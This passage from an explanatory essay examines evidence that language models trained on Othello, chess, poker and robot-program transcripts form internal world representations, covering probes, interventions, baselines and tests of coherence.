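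The middle position also implies that a model can track a world state without having much meaning, or have meaning without tracking a world state. A model might record which chests are empty and use the record only to avoid one kind of impossible sentence. It would have a causal world model, but only a small part of the role of "empty". Another model might handle many inferences about justice without keeping track of any chest. Researchers could test how much of the role a model has by changing its record of one chest and counting the differently worded inferences that change as a result, such as whether the chest is lighter, whether a thief would bother to open it and whether there is room for Anna's hat.

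## What Othello-GPT represents beyond its list of moves

Nobody can list everything that should follow from a chest being empty. In a board game, the rules settle what follows from each position, so researchers can change a network's record of a single disc and check every move it then predicts. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the game of Othello, and other researchers have since re-examined their network, Othello-GPT, many times. (The first author, Kenneth Li, is not the Li who led the beaker study.)

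### Why the moves don't show the board

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

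A game transcript lists only the squares where the players put their discs, for example E3, D3, C4. The table shows how these three moves change the board.

| | C4 | D3 | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | black | white | empty | white | black |
| Black plays E3 | empty | empty | black | white | black | black | black |
| White plays D3 | empty | white | white | white | black | black | black |
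| Black plays C4 | black | white | black | white | black | black | black |

A reader can easily tell from a transcript which squares are occupied, because discs never leave the board, but has to replay the game to find out their colours. For example, the disc on D4 turns from black to white and back, although D4 never appears in the list of moves.

### Twenty million random games

Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 512 activations per position. Each of the 60 playable squares has its own token, and the tokens don't indicate that C4 is next to D4, or that there is a board. The network learned from 20 million games in which a program picked legal moves at random. These games involve no strategy, so the best forecast of the next move divides the probability among the legal moves.

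On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorised transcripts, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%. A version trained on only about 140,000 human tournament games predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

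### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to decide whether it was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. The table gives the probes' error rates on activations from the seventh layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28.7% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Nonlinear | 26.2% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

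The nonlinear probe's error rate fell from 26.2% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one. This drop can't be due to the probe's power alone, because on the untrained network it did little better than the linear probe. But linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer of the trained network, so Melanie Mitchell suspected that the nonlinear probe, rather than Othello-GPT, had computed the board state.

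Li and colleagues also plotted the probes' weights for the 64 squares in three dimensions and joined the neighbouring squares. The points formed a bent sheet resembling the board. The same plot for an untrained network showed a jumbled grid.

### Changing a disc

Kenneth Li's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, explains the next experiment with a story about a crow. The crow sits outside a window, where it can't see the board, and hears two people call out their Othello moves. After a while it calls out legal moves itself. One of the players then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged like the pieces on the board. When the other player secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the crow has only overheard messages,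 but the players can inspect and alter the seeds it uses to produce its own. Li doesn't say whether the crow understands the game.

Rearranging the seeds corresponds to this procedure:

1. The researchers take a partial game and choose a disc whose colour they want to reverse.
2. At the fourth layer, they adjust the activations for the latest move in small steps until the probe reports the new colour. The moves in the input stay the same.
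3. They let the next layer run and adjust its activations too, and so on up to the last layer. One adjustment isn't enough, because later layers also draw on earlier positions in the text, where the activations still reflect the old colour.
4. If the altered board has N legal moves, they take the network's N most probable moves and count the illegal ones it included and the legal ones it missed.

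They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in a legal game and 1,000 that can't, such as boards with two separate groups of discs. For comparison, they scored the network's unaltered predictions against the same altered boards.

| Altered board | Average errors without the intervention | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Can occur in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Can't occur in a legal game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

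Both lists contain N moves, so the network misses one legal move for each illegal move it lists, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board over 1,000 boards is 120 errors, or 60 pairs. The network's list was therefore completely right for at least 940 of the boards, and for at least 970 of the impossible ones.

The impossible boards are the stronger evidence because no transcript leads to them, so the network can't have found the right moves by matching the position to a sequence from its training. The later layers apparently work out which moves are legal from the board they receive.

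Li and colleagues used the same method to find which discs a prediction depends on. They reversed the discs one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, which are the opposing discs it would trap and the disc at the far end of the line. In the network trained on tournament games, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

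Othello also avoids a problem with the three-square game, where records of the counter's position and of the legal next moves would look identical. Many different Othello boards have the same legal moves, so a probe that classifies 98% of squares correctly must be reading discs that don't affect which moves are legal. A list of legal moves would not include those discs.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because their labels recorded each disc's colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes then predicted the labels almost perfectly.

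| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

To see why the labels matter, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

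colour = t × m

If the activations contain m and t, a nonlinear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can't, for the same reason it couldn't compute from the log whether the lamp was on.

The failed probe's accuracy fits this explanation. About 47% of squares are empty, and a linear probe can identify those. If it does no better than chance on the colour of the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5, or 73.5%, close to the 75.0% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

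The relative code also makes sense for the network, because swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged. A network that uses "mine" and "yours" therefore needs to learn the rules only once. Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads (parallel units within a layer's attention step) that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's.

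This result largely removes the suspicion that the probe itself computed the board state, because no weighted sum of the moves can reproduce the flips. It also made the interventions simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from the nonlinear method. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased the disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

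Nanda and colleagues then looked at how the network computes the board state. It identifies the empty squares almost at once. A probe could tell whether a square was empty 76.8% of the time before the first attention step and 98.9% of the time immediately after it. The activations also indicate which discs the latest move has flipped. When the researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of these discs, the network's predictions largely changed to match a board where that disc had not been flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49.

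But the network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than it computed the complete board, and this became more common as the board filled up. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule could often succeed. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions at this stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms, and later studies, discussed below, examine whether these form a coherent model or only a set of heuristics.

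Nanda and colleagues also take the result as a warning about the assumptions researchers bring to a probe. Black and white are the obvious labels for a person looking at a board, but the transcripts don't contain those labels, and swapping the colours throughout would not change the training data. The result partly answers the complaint that the researcher supplies the interpretation, because researchers chose both sets of labels but only one matched how the network had organised its activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that even these probes miss some of that organisation, because they treat "mine at C4" and "mine at D4" as unrelated, although the two share a colour and differ only in the square.

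### Seven models and a method without probes

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) thought these studies relied too heavily on probes, which can exploit accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges information as a whole. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello transcripts. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary text didn't help, and many models learned the game more slowly after it. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 2.8% to 6.2% of their answers were wrong.

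Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with one another instead of fitting probes. They ran the same games through two models, recorded the activations of the final layer, and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. In the supervised version, they fitted the map using pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they trained a separate network to identify which model each set of activations came from, and adjusted the map until that network failed. For the seven pairs of models they tested, the unsupervised similarity after mapping was between 72.6% and 97.2%, where 100% means that the activations point in the same direction.

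They consider this more direct evidence of a world model than the probes had given, and a counterexample to Bender and Koller, but it shows less than that. The method measures how similar two models are to each other, without reference to a board. Two models that tracked only how far the game had progressed and which squares were occupied would probably be similar too. The models compared had also seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time. The models therefore can't have shared both an accurate representation of the board and the rules for using it.

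Another of their results relates more directly to the board's layout. In the positions they show for their two best models, the square whose embedding was most similar to the predicted move's was next to it on the board. The study mainly shows that learning to play legally doesn't depend on one network design.

### How much of the score comes from flips

Someone who ignored flips could still get much of an Othello board right. After the moves E3, D3 and C4, a person who remembers only the starting position and which player placed each disc will be wrong only about E4. Garg made this idea precise in an October 2026 reanalysis of Othello-GPT and several other published probes.

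The floor depends on which summary of the input one chooses. For a numerical fact T and a summary O,

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T) is how much T varies overall, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much it still varies, on average, among cases with the same summary. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For facts that fall into categories, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

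share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Since the ceiling for Othello is 1, Garg had to estimate only the floor, and did so by training ordinary classifiers on three increasingly informative summaries, none of which simulated any flips:

| Information about each square | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its position and the number of the move | 0.62 |
| Also whether it was one of the last four moves, and its distance from the latest | 0.66 |
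| Also whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago | 0.80 |

The last summary amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. It identifies every empty square, which is about 46% of the board, and the classifier got 64% of the occupied squares right. Its overall accuracy should therefore be about 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64, or 0.81. The measured accuracy was 0.80 when discs were labelled black or white and 0.81 when they were labelled mine or theirs.

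Remembering who placed each disc sets a higher baseline than an untrained network does. The nonlinear probe that Li and colleagues fitted to an untrained Othello-GPT classified only 73.8% of squares correctly.

Garg then fitted new probes to the original network's activations, using 1,000 random games.

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black and white | 0.80 | 0.745 | −30% |
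| Nonlinear, black and white | 0.80 | 0.892 | 45% |
| Linear, mine and theirs | 0.81 | 0.986 | 92% |

In the last row, the probe could improve on the floor by at most 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and it improves by 0.986 − 0.81 = 0.176. That is 93% of the possible improvement, or 92% with Garg's unrounded figures. The linear black and white probe falls below the floor, so its score is no evidence that the network has computed any flips.

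The 45% for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study. The original probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would be about 92% of the possible improvement over the same baseline, though the test games were different. A nonlinear probe has to learn from its examples how turn and ownership determine a disc's colour. The relative labels don't require this step, and 4,700 positions were enough for them.

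The calculation answers one part of the objection that a recovered state is only a function of the input. The transcript does determine the board, but knowing only who placed each disc gets about a fifth of the squares wrong, and a linear probe can read nearly all of those from the network's activations. The network has therefore done most of the computation needed to track flips. That share depends on the choice of floor, and Garg notes that a summary that estimated flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor and reduce the 92%. The result doesn't address the claim that an Othello board is itself just a pattern in strings. The reanalysis also doesn't test whether the network uses what the probe reads. The evidence for that comes from the interventions.

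### Illegal moves

A world model in the stricter sense includes the rules by which the state changes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for traces of these rules by sorting illegal moves into three classes: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that only the opponent could legally make.

Othello-GPT gave little probability to any of the three classes of illegal moves, though their total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the network's 0.01% error rate, which counts only its top choice. Linear probes on the fifth layer could separate legal moves from illegal ones and also tell the three classes apart. The separation of legal from illegal moves is unsurprising, because training rewards the network for it. The separation of the three classes is more informative,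 because an ideal forecast gives every illegal move zero probability and doesn't require the network to distinguish why a move is illegal.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure ranks the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They haven't yet tested whether changing the activations along these directions would make the network break a particular rule.

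### Chess

Random Othello games are an unusual kind of text, but Nanda and colleagues' techniques worked poorly on the version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that this was due to a shortage of games, so he turned to chess, which has billions of human games online. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million transcripts such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. By the tenth turn, all 100 games in a sample differed from every game in the training data.

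Each square of a chessboard can be in 13 states, since it may be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. A linear probe on the larger network identified the state of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on untrained networks. Karvonen applied the lesson from Othello by fitting separate probes for white's moves and black's.

The comparison with untrained networks doesn't show how accurately the board could be read from the list of moves alone. A chess move reveals more about the board than an Othello move does, since "Nf3" means a knight is now on f3. But the notation usually omits the square the knight came from, so a network that tracks the board accurately has to work out which square is now empty. A natural baseline for chess would be a readout that records the last piece to arrive at each square.

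In the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. He checked whether the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Before the intervention, about 41% of moves were legal on that board, and most of the illegal ones moved the missing piece. After it, 92% of the larger network's moves were legal, and 90% of the smaller network's. The method was less precise than in Othello, and deleting one pawn also made the network's record of other pawns less distinct.

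The chess networks also represented the players' skill, which the rules of the game don't determine. The transcripts never give the players' ratings, but stronger players tend to choose different moves, so an estimate of their strength helps predict the next move. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the untrained network. Karvonen then added a "high skill" direction to the activations and had the networks play against Stockfish, a chess program, at its lowest level. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random opening resembled weak play, and that the unmodified network continued in the same style.

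Unlike the position of a bishop, a player's rating isn't determined by the moves, because two players of different strength can make the same ones. A network can only estimate the rating from the transcript.

### Poker

In poker, the hidden facts are part of the game itself. Each player holds cards that the others can't see, and the bets indicate what these might be without settling it. As with the lamp's smudged log, a network that reads only the public record and one player's cards can at most have a belief, here a probability for each set of cards an opponent might hold. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, express the best prediction of the next token as

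P(next token | history) = Σ P(next token | z, history) × P(z | history)

where the sum runs over every possible hidden state z. In Othello, a single board has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0, so the sum has only one term.

Suppose an opponent has a strong hand 25% of the time, and raises with 80% of strong hands and 20% of weak ones. After a raise, the probability of a strong hand is

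(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

If the opponent behaves the same way in the next round, the chance of another raise is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2, or 54%. Before the first raise, the same calculation would have given 35%. To predict the second raise well, a network has to account for what the first one revealed, even though nobody has shown a card.

Kamel and colleagues trained a network with GPT-2's architecture on more than two million simulated six-player poker hands. A nonlinear probe could identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 98% of the time, and a linear probe about 80%. The visible cards determine the rank, so this resembles reading an Othello board.

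Kamel and colleagues hid the cards of every player but one and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games. The researchers take this as a sign that the network represents the strength of a hand under uncertainty.

But a correlation of 0.59 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.35, and they didn't compare it with a baseline. A readout that used only the player's own cards and the shared cards on the table might do as well, without any belief about the other hands, because two aces are a good hand whatever the opponents do. A better test would keep the visible cards the same and change only the betting. If the network holds a belief about an opponent's cards, a raise from someone who rarely bluffs should lower the estimated chance of winning more than a raise from someone who bluffs often.

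## An experiment that separates what the model computes from what the probe learns

A nonlinear probe could work out how strong a poker hand is from the visible cards, even if the network had not. Comparisons with untrained networks give only a rough idea of how much a probe computes for itself. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested this more directly by keeping a network's activations and changing the facts that the probe had to find in them. They used a small programming language because researchers can change what a command means without changing the text of the programs.

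### A robot in a grid

The programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Of the five commands, "move" takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, "turnRight" and "turnLeft" turn it on the spot, and "putMarker" and "pickMarker" change the number of markers on its square. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each command produces exactly one new state.

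Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training text consisted of the five pairs of starting and final grids, with one token per square, followed by the program. The texts never showed the robot partway through a program. They then trained a transformer with 350 million weights, starting from random values, to predict the next token in these texts.

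To test the network, the researchers gave it 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write the programs. For the first half of training, it mostly repeated itself, at one point answering every problem with nine "pickMarker" commands, and only about 10% of its programs worked. Over the next quarter, its programs became much more varied, and the share that worked rose to 25%. In the last quarter, the variety hardly changed, but the share that worked rose to 92.4%.

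Jin and Rinard recorded the network's activations, averaged over the layers, as it wrote each command. They trained probes to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. A probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies. For the state that the next command would produce, the final scores were 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% with one hidden layer and 82.3% with two. During the second half of training, the scores rose with the share of working programs (R² between 0.82 and 0.90). This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, since many things improve together during training.

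The network could not simply have recalled these states from its training texts, because the shortest training program had six commands and no final grid showed the result of a shorter one. The probe with one hidden layer still identified the robot's position 92.9% of the time after one command, 74.9% after five and 62.2% after eight. Small errors accumulating from step to step would produce such a steady decline. However, the linear probe's accuracy for direction jumped at six commands, which Jin and Rinard took as a sign of some recall.

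### Swapping the meanings

Another possibility is that the activations contain only the grids and the commands so far, and that the probe has learned to run the program. Jin and Rinard tested this as follows:

1. They took the programs that the network had written, along with the recorded activations.
2. They gave the commands new meanings and ran the same programs from the same starting grids. This produced a new state after each command.
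3. They trained a new probe of the same design to read the new states from the old activations.
4. They compared its score with the original probe's.

If the activations contain only a list of commands, each probe has to learn what five words do and apply them in order, so the two should do about equally well. But if the network has already computed where the robot is under the original meanings, the original probe can read that position directly. The new probe has to convert it to the state under the new meanings, or reconstruct that state from whatever the activations retain of the commands.

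Jin and Rinard used two sets of new meanings. The "flip" set swaps left and right turns. In the "adversarial" set, "turnRight" moves the robot forward, "move" and "putMarker" turn it left, and "turnLeft" and "pickMarker" turn it right. The table shows where three short programs leave a robot that starts in open space, facing north.

| Program | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
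| turnRight, move | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| turnRight, turnRight | At start, facing south | At start, facing south | 2 north, facing north |
| turnLeft, turnLeft | At start, facing south | At start, facing south | At start, facing south |

If a network stores the commands, its activations contain enough information for a probe to recover any column. If it instead stores only the starting state and the current state under the original meanings, the last two programs produce identical activations, although their adversarial states differ. When those two programs are equally common, a probe can identify their adversarial states at most half the time. The flipped state is easier to recover because, without obstacles, it is a mirror image of the original.

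The table shows the scores at the end of training.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every new probe did worse than the original, and the adversarial meanings caused the larger drop, as expected if the network had computed the original states. But the largest probe still scored 76.1% under meanings that the network had never encountered. The activations evidently retain a lot of information about the commands, and a probe with two hidden layers can do much of the execution itself. The gap between the scores therefore provides the evidence about what the network computes, and the 82.3% alone is weak evidence.

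### A corrected version

A year after first posting the study, Jin and Rinard (2024) pointed out two flaws in their own control in *Latent Causal Probing*. The network's input included the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so even a plain copy of the text would help the original probe more than the new one. The adversarial task is also harder in itself because all five commands move or turn the robot, while under the original meanings the two marker commands do neither.

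In the new experiment, the researchers fed the network random programs and replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting one. They rotated the meanings of only three commands, so that "turnRight" turned the robot left, "turnLeft" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. This amounts to renaming the commands, so the new language is no harder to learn than the old one.

Let acc(A, B) be the score of a probe for meanings B on a network trained on texts produced with meanings A. Let M be the original meanings and M′ the rotated ones. The contribution of the network's training is

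acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

To measure this directly, one would have to train a second network on M′. But if acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), then

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring the left-hand side requires only a second probe, and any positive value is a lower bound on the network's contribution. Jin and Rinard argue that the condition holds because the two languages are symmetrical. The symmetry is exact when two commands swap meanings, and swapping "move" and "turnLeft" gave nearly the same results as the three-way rotation.

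The gap remained positive for all three probes. The training programs had 6 to 10 commands. For states after that many commands, the gap was about 12 points for the probe with one hidden layer (raw score about 48%) and 15 points for the probe with two (about 51%). For shorter and longer programs, the raw scores were higher, at 52% and 58%, but the gaps were only about 4 and 7 points, so a probe can score higher while providing weaker evidence about the network.

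When Jin and Rinard exchanged only left and right turns, the gap disappeared. This doesn't refute their conclusion, since a lower bound of zero is compatible with a real contribution, but it suggests that the flip result in the original study came mostly from the visible final grids. In an appendix to that study, the flip gap for the current state was at most 0.4 points when empty grids replaced the final ones, which supports the same explanation. The rotated meanings therefore provide better evidence than either of the original swaps.

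### Whether the grids count as form

In Bender and Koller's Java test, a system trains on code alone and then has to run a program. Jin and Rinard's network trained on texts that included inputs and outputs, and it wrote programs instead of running them. It came closest to running one in the appendix experiment, where it received starting grids, empty final grids and a random program. The largest probe scored 82.5% at reading the state after the latest command, compared with 77.7% for the adversarial meanings.

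The training examples are arguably still only form. The network receives each grid as 64 more tokens, with nothing to indicate which token is the robot, which squares are neighbours, or that the program turns one grid into the other. Next-token prediction was enough, and Jin and Rinard didn't also equip the network to interpret the grids, which Bender and Koller had thought a developer would need to do for unit tests.

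The opposite argument starts from Bender and Koller's view that a program's meaning is a function from inputs to outputs. On that view, the five pairs of grids printed next to the program are five samples of its meaning, so the texts contain both the expression and part of what it means, somewhat like photographs with captions. Bender and Koller explicitly excluded such samples from the Java test.

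The second answer fits their wording better, so the study isn't a counterexample to the Java test. But the pairs show only what whole programs do, so the network still had to work out the intermediate steps. Several accounts of those steps can fit the same text. In an example from Jin and Rinard, "putMarker" sends the robot to a random square, and "turnRight" brings it back, puts down the marker and then turns it. After both commands, the grid looks the same as it would under the ordinary meanings. The gaps of 4 and 7 points suggest that the network tended towards the ordinary meanings even for program lengths whose results it had never seen.

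### Later work on running programs

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later tested how swapped meanings affect what large models write. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, they gave models short programs in a simple version of the language C, with formal rules for running them. In one variant, the rules exchanged the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction. In another, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient script replaced the usual ones. The table shows how often three of the models gave the correct final state for programs adapted from human-written code, when the rules were written in one of the two formats tested.

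| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what they associate with a symbol instead of following the supplied rules. Llama handled unfamiliar symbols much better than familiar ones with new meanings, which supports this. But a model that had learned the real meaning of "+" and couldn't set it aside would fail in the same way, so the result doesn't distinguish a superficial association from a learned meaning. Gemini's near-perfect score shows that some models can apply new meanings, at least in simple programs. On much more complicated, randomly generated programs, its accuracy fell from 69% to 26% when the meanings changed.

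*Thinking Machines* (2025), a discussion of mathematical reasoning in language models, argues that their ability to keep track of a program's state comes from statistical regularities in code and is "not grounded in a genuine internal simulation of execution". Jin and Rinard's results show that one need not exclude the other, because their network learned only from regularities in text and still learned to represent states under the original meanings. But their network was small and its language tiny, and the same may not hold for models trained on ordinary code. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that linear probes can find information about programs in models trained as coding agents. In *CodeRL+* (2025), additional training on how programs execute made the values of variables easier to read from a model's activations, so training on writing code had evidently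 left room for improvement.

None of these results shows that a model uses the states it represents. In the MIT News article *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard acknowledged that the robot experiments were "not designed to answer" that question.

A model can also represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the language model Pythia-1.4B lists that matched six names with tasks, followed by distracting words and a question about one of the names. The fully trained model chose the wrong task in 272 of 400 trials, but a probe identified the right one in 225 of those. In a related experiment, pushing the activations in the direction of the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same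 size. They caution that this doesn't show the unaltered model relies on that direction.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, traced the information a network uses to answer. They trained it on 17-line programs in which each line but the last gives a letter a digit or the value of another letter, and the last line is a query about one letter. After "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", the answer to a query about z is 8. The network answered more than 99.9% of new queries correctly. They then copied in activations from a version of the program with a different starting digit. When they did this at the right layer and at a point along the chain from b to z, the network often answered with the new digit. The answer therefore depended on values that the network had passed from line to line.

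Earlier in training, the same network mostly guessed the digit on the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time. The trained network still used this shortcut when the correct digit was on the first line and the chain had more than one step. In those cases, it copied the digit straight to the end of the program in an early layer, without following the chain.

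## Whether the recovered states form a coherent model or a set of heuristics

The network that learned to follow chains of variables also kept a shortcut for answers on the first line, and both methods gave correct answers. Similarly, a network that tracks an Othello board correctly might apply the rules of the game, combine hundreds of rules of thumb that each cover a few squares and are usually right, or do both. Some researchers would call only the first method a world model, because rules of thumb can fail in situations that the training data didn't cover.

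Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, illustrates the difference between a coherent model and a set of heuristics with two ways of predicting the planets' positions. An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system whose parts move as the planets do, so people can use it to answer many questions about where the planets will be. Ptolemy's astronomy added circles to circles until the predictions fitted the observations. Mitchell thinks a world model should be abstract and easy to use as well as accurate. Someone who understands Othello could play it on a ten-by-ten board, but a list of rules about particular squares would be little help there.

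### Local rules inside Othello-GPT

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen and three other researchers studied how the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games computes the state of the board. One rule in the network's first two layers shifts its record of B4, C4 and D4 towards one player's colour when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. Because the rule depends only on whether the squares are occupied, it sometimes gives the wrong colour, and later layers correct it.

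The researchers found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make a move legal. The researchers identified 610 neurons (single units in the MLP layers) that each respond almost perfectly to a group of patterns for one move. Such neurons in just three layers covered 75.2% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. The researchers' best guess was that the network is "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they couldn't rule out that it also uses a concise algorithm.

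Readers of the post questioned the contrast between heuristics and an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. If the checks ran in parallel, as they do in a transformer, an observer could mistake them for unrelated rules. Another reader argued that a transformer can't simply replay the game, because the finished board for one move exists only in a late layer, and the earlier layers that compute the board for the next move can't use it.

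A follow-up, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes the network's rules for flipping discs with a single template: a number of discs to flip, in a given direction, before a disc of the other colour. If all the rules fit this template, together they come close to the actual rule of Othello. But the template is the researcher's summary, and the network may have learned each case separately, so it's hard to tell from the individual rules alone whether the network keeps a coherent record of the board.

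### Two tests of coherence

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that depend only on which sequences a model allows. They considered worlds with a finite number of states, where fixed rules determine which symbols are legal in each state and which state comes next.

Checking only whether a model's next predicted move is legal can miss serious failures. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time without any record of the board. Researchers have to look more than one move ahead to expose this failure. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, for any two genuinely different states of such a game, at least one sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other.

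Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from this:

- *Compression* tests whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state.
- *Distinction* tests whether it separates two histories that lead to different states. *Recall* is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the model recognises. *Precision* is the share of the differences it draws that are real.

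The three-square game needs a fourth square to illustrate these measures. The counter still starts on square 1. Squares 2 and 3 now allow the same next moves, R and L, but the sequence RR is legal from square 2 and illegal from square 3.

Suppose a network accepts every move except a third R in a row. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since three Rs in a row are legal only from square 1. The histories R R L and R L R both end on square 2, so RR is legal after either. The network accepts RR after R R L but rejects it after R L R, where it would make three Rs in a row, so the compression score for this pair is 0.

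For distinction, compare the histories R, which ends on square 2, and R R, which ends on square 3. Three continuations of up to four moves are legal from square 2, become illegal from square 3 only at their last move, and so distinguish the two:

| Continuation | Network after R | Network after R R | Separates the histories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R | Refuses | Refuses | No |
| L R R R | Refuses | Refuses | No |
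| R L R R | Allows | Refuses | Yes |

Recall is therefore 1/3. Precision is 0, because the shortest continuation that the network allows after R but not after R R is a single R, which is legal after both. A network that allowed every move would score 1 for compression and 0 for recall, so neither measure is enough on its own.

A real network gives every symbol a nonzero probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its symbols has a probability above 1%. To measure compression, they take a pair of histories, generate 30 continuations after one, and check whether each is also allowed after the other. If even one is not, the pair scores 0. This standard is strict, because a network that allowed each continuation 97.7% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail about half of the pairs.

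### Taxi rides in Manhattan

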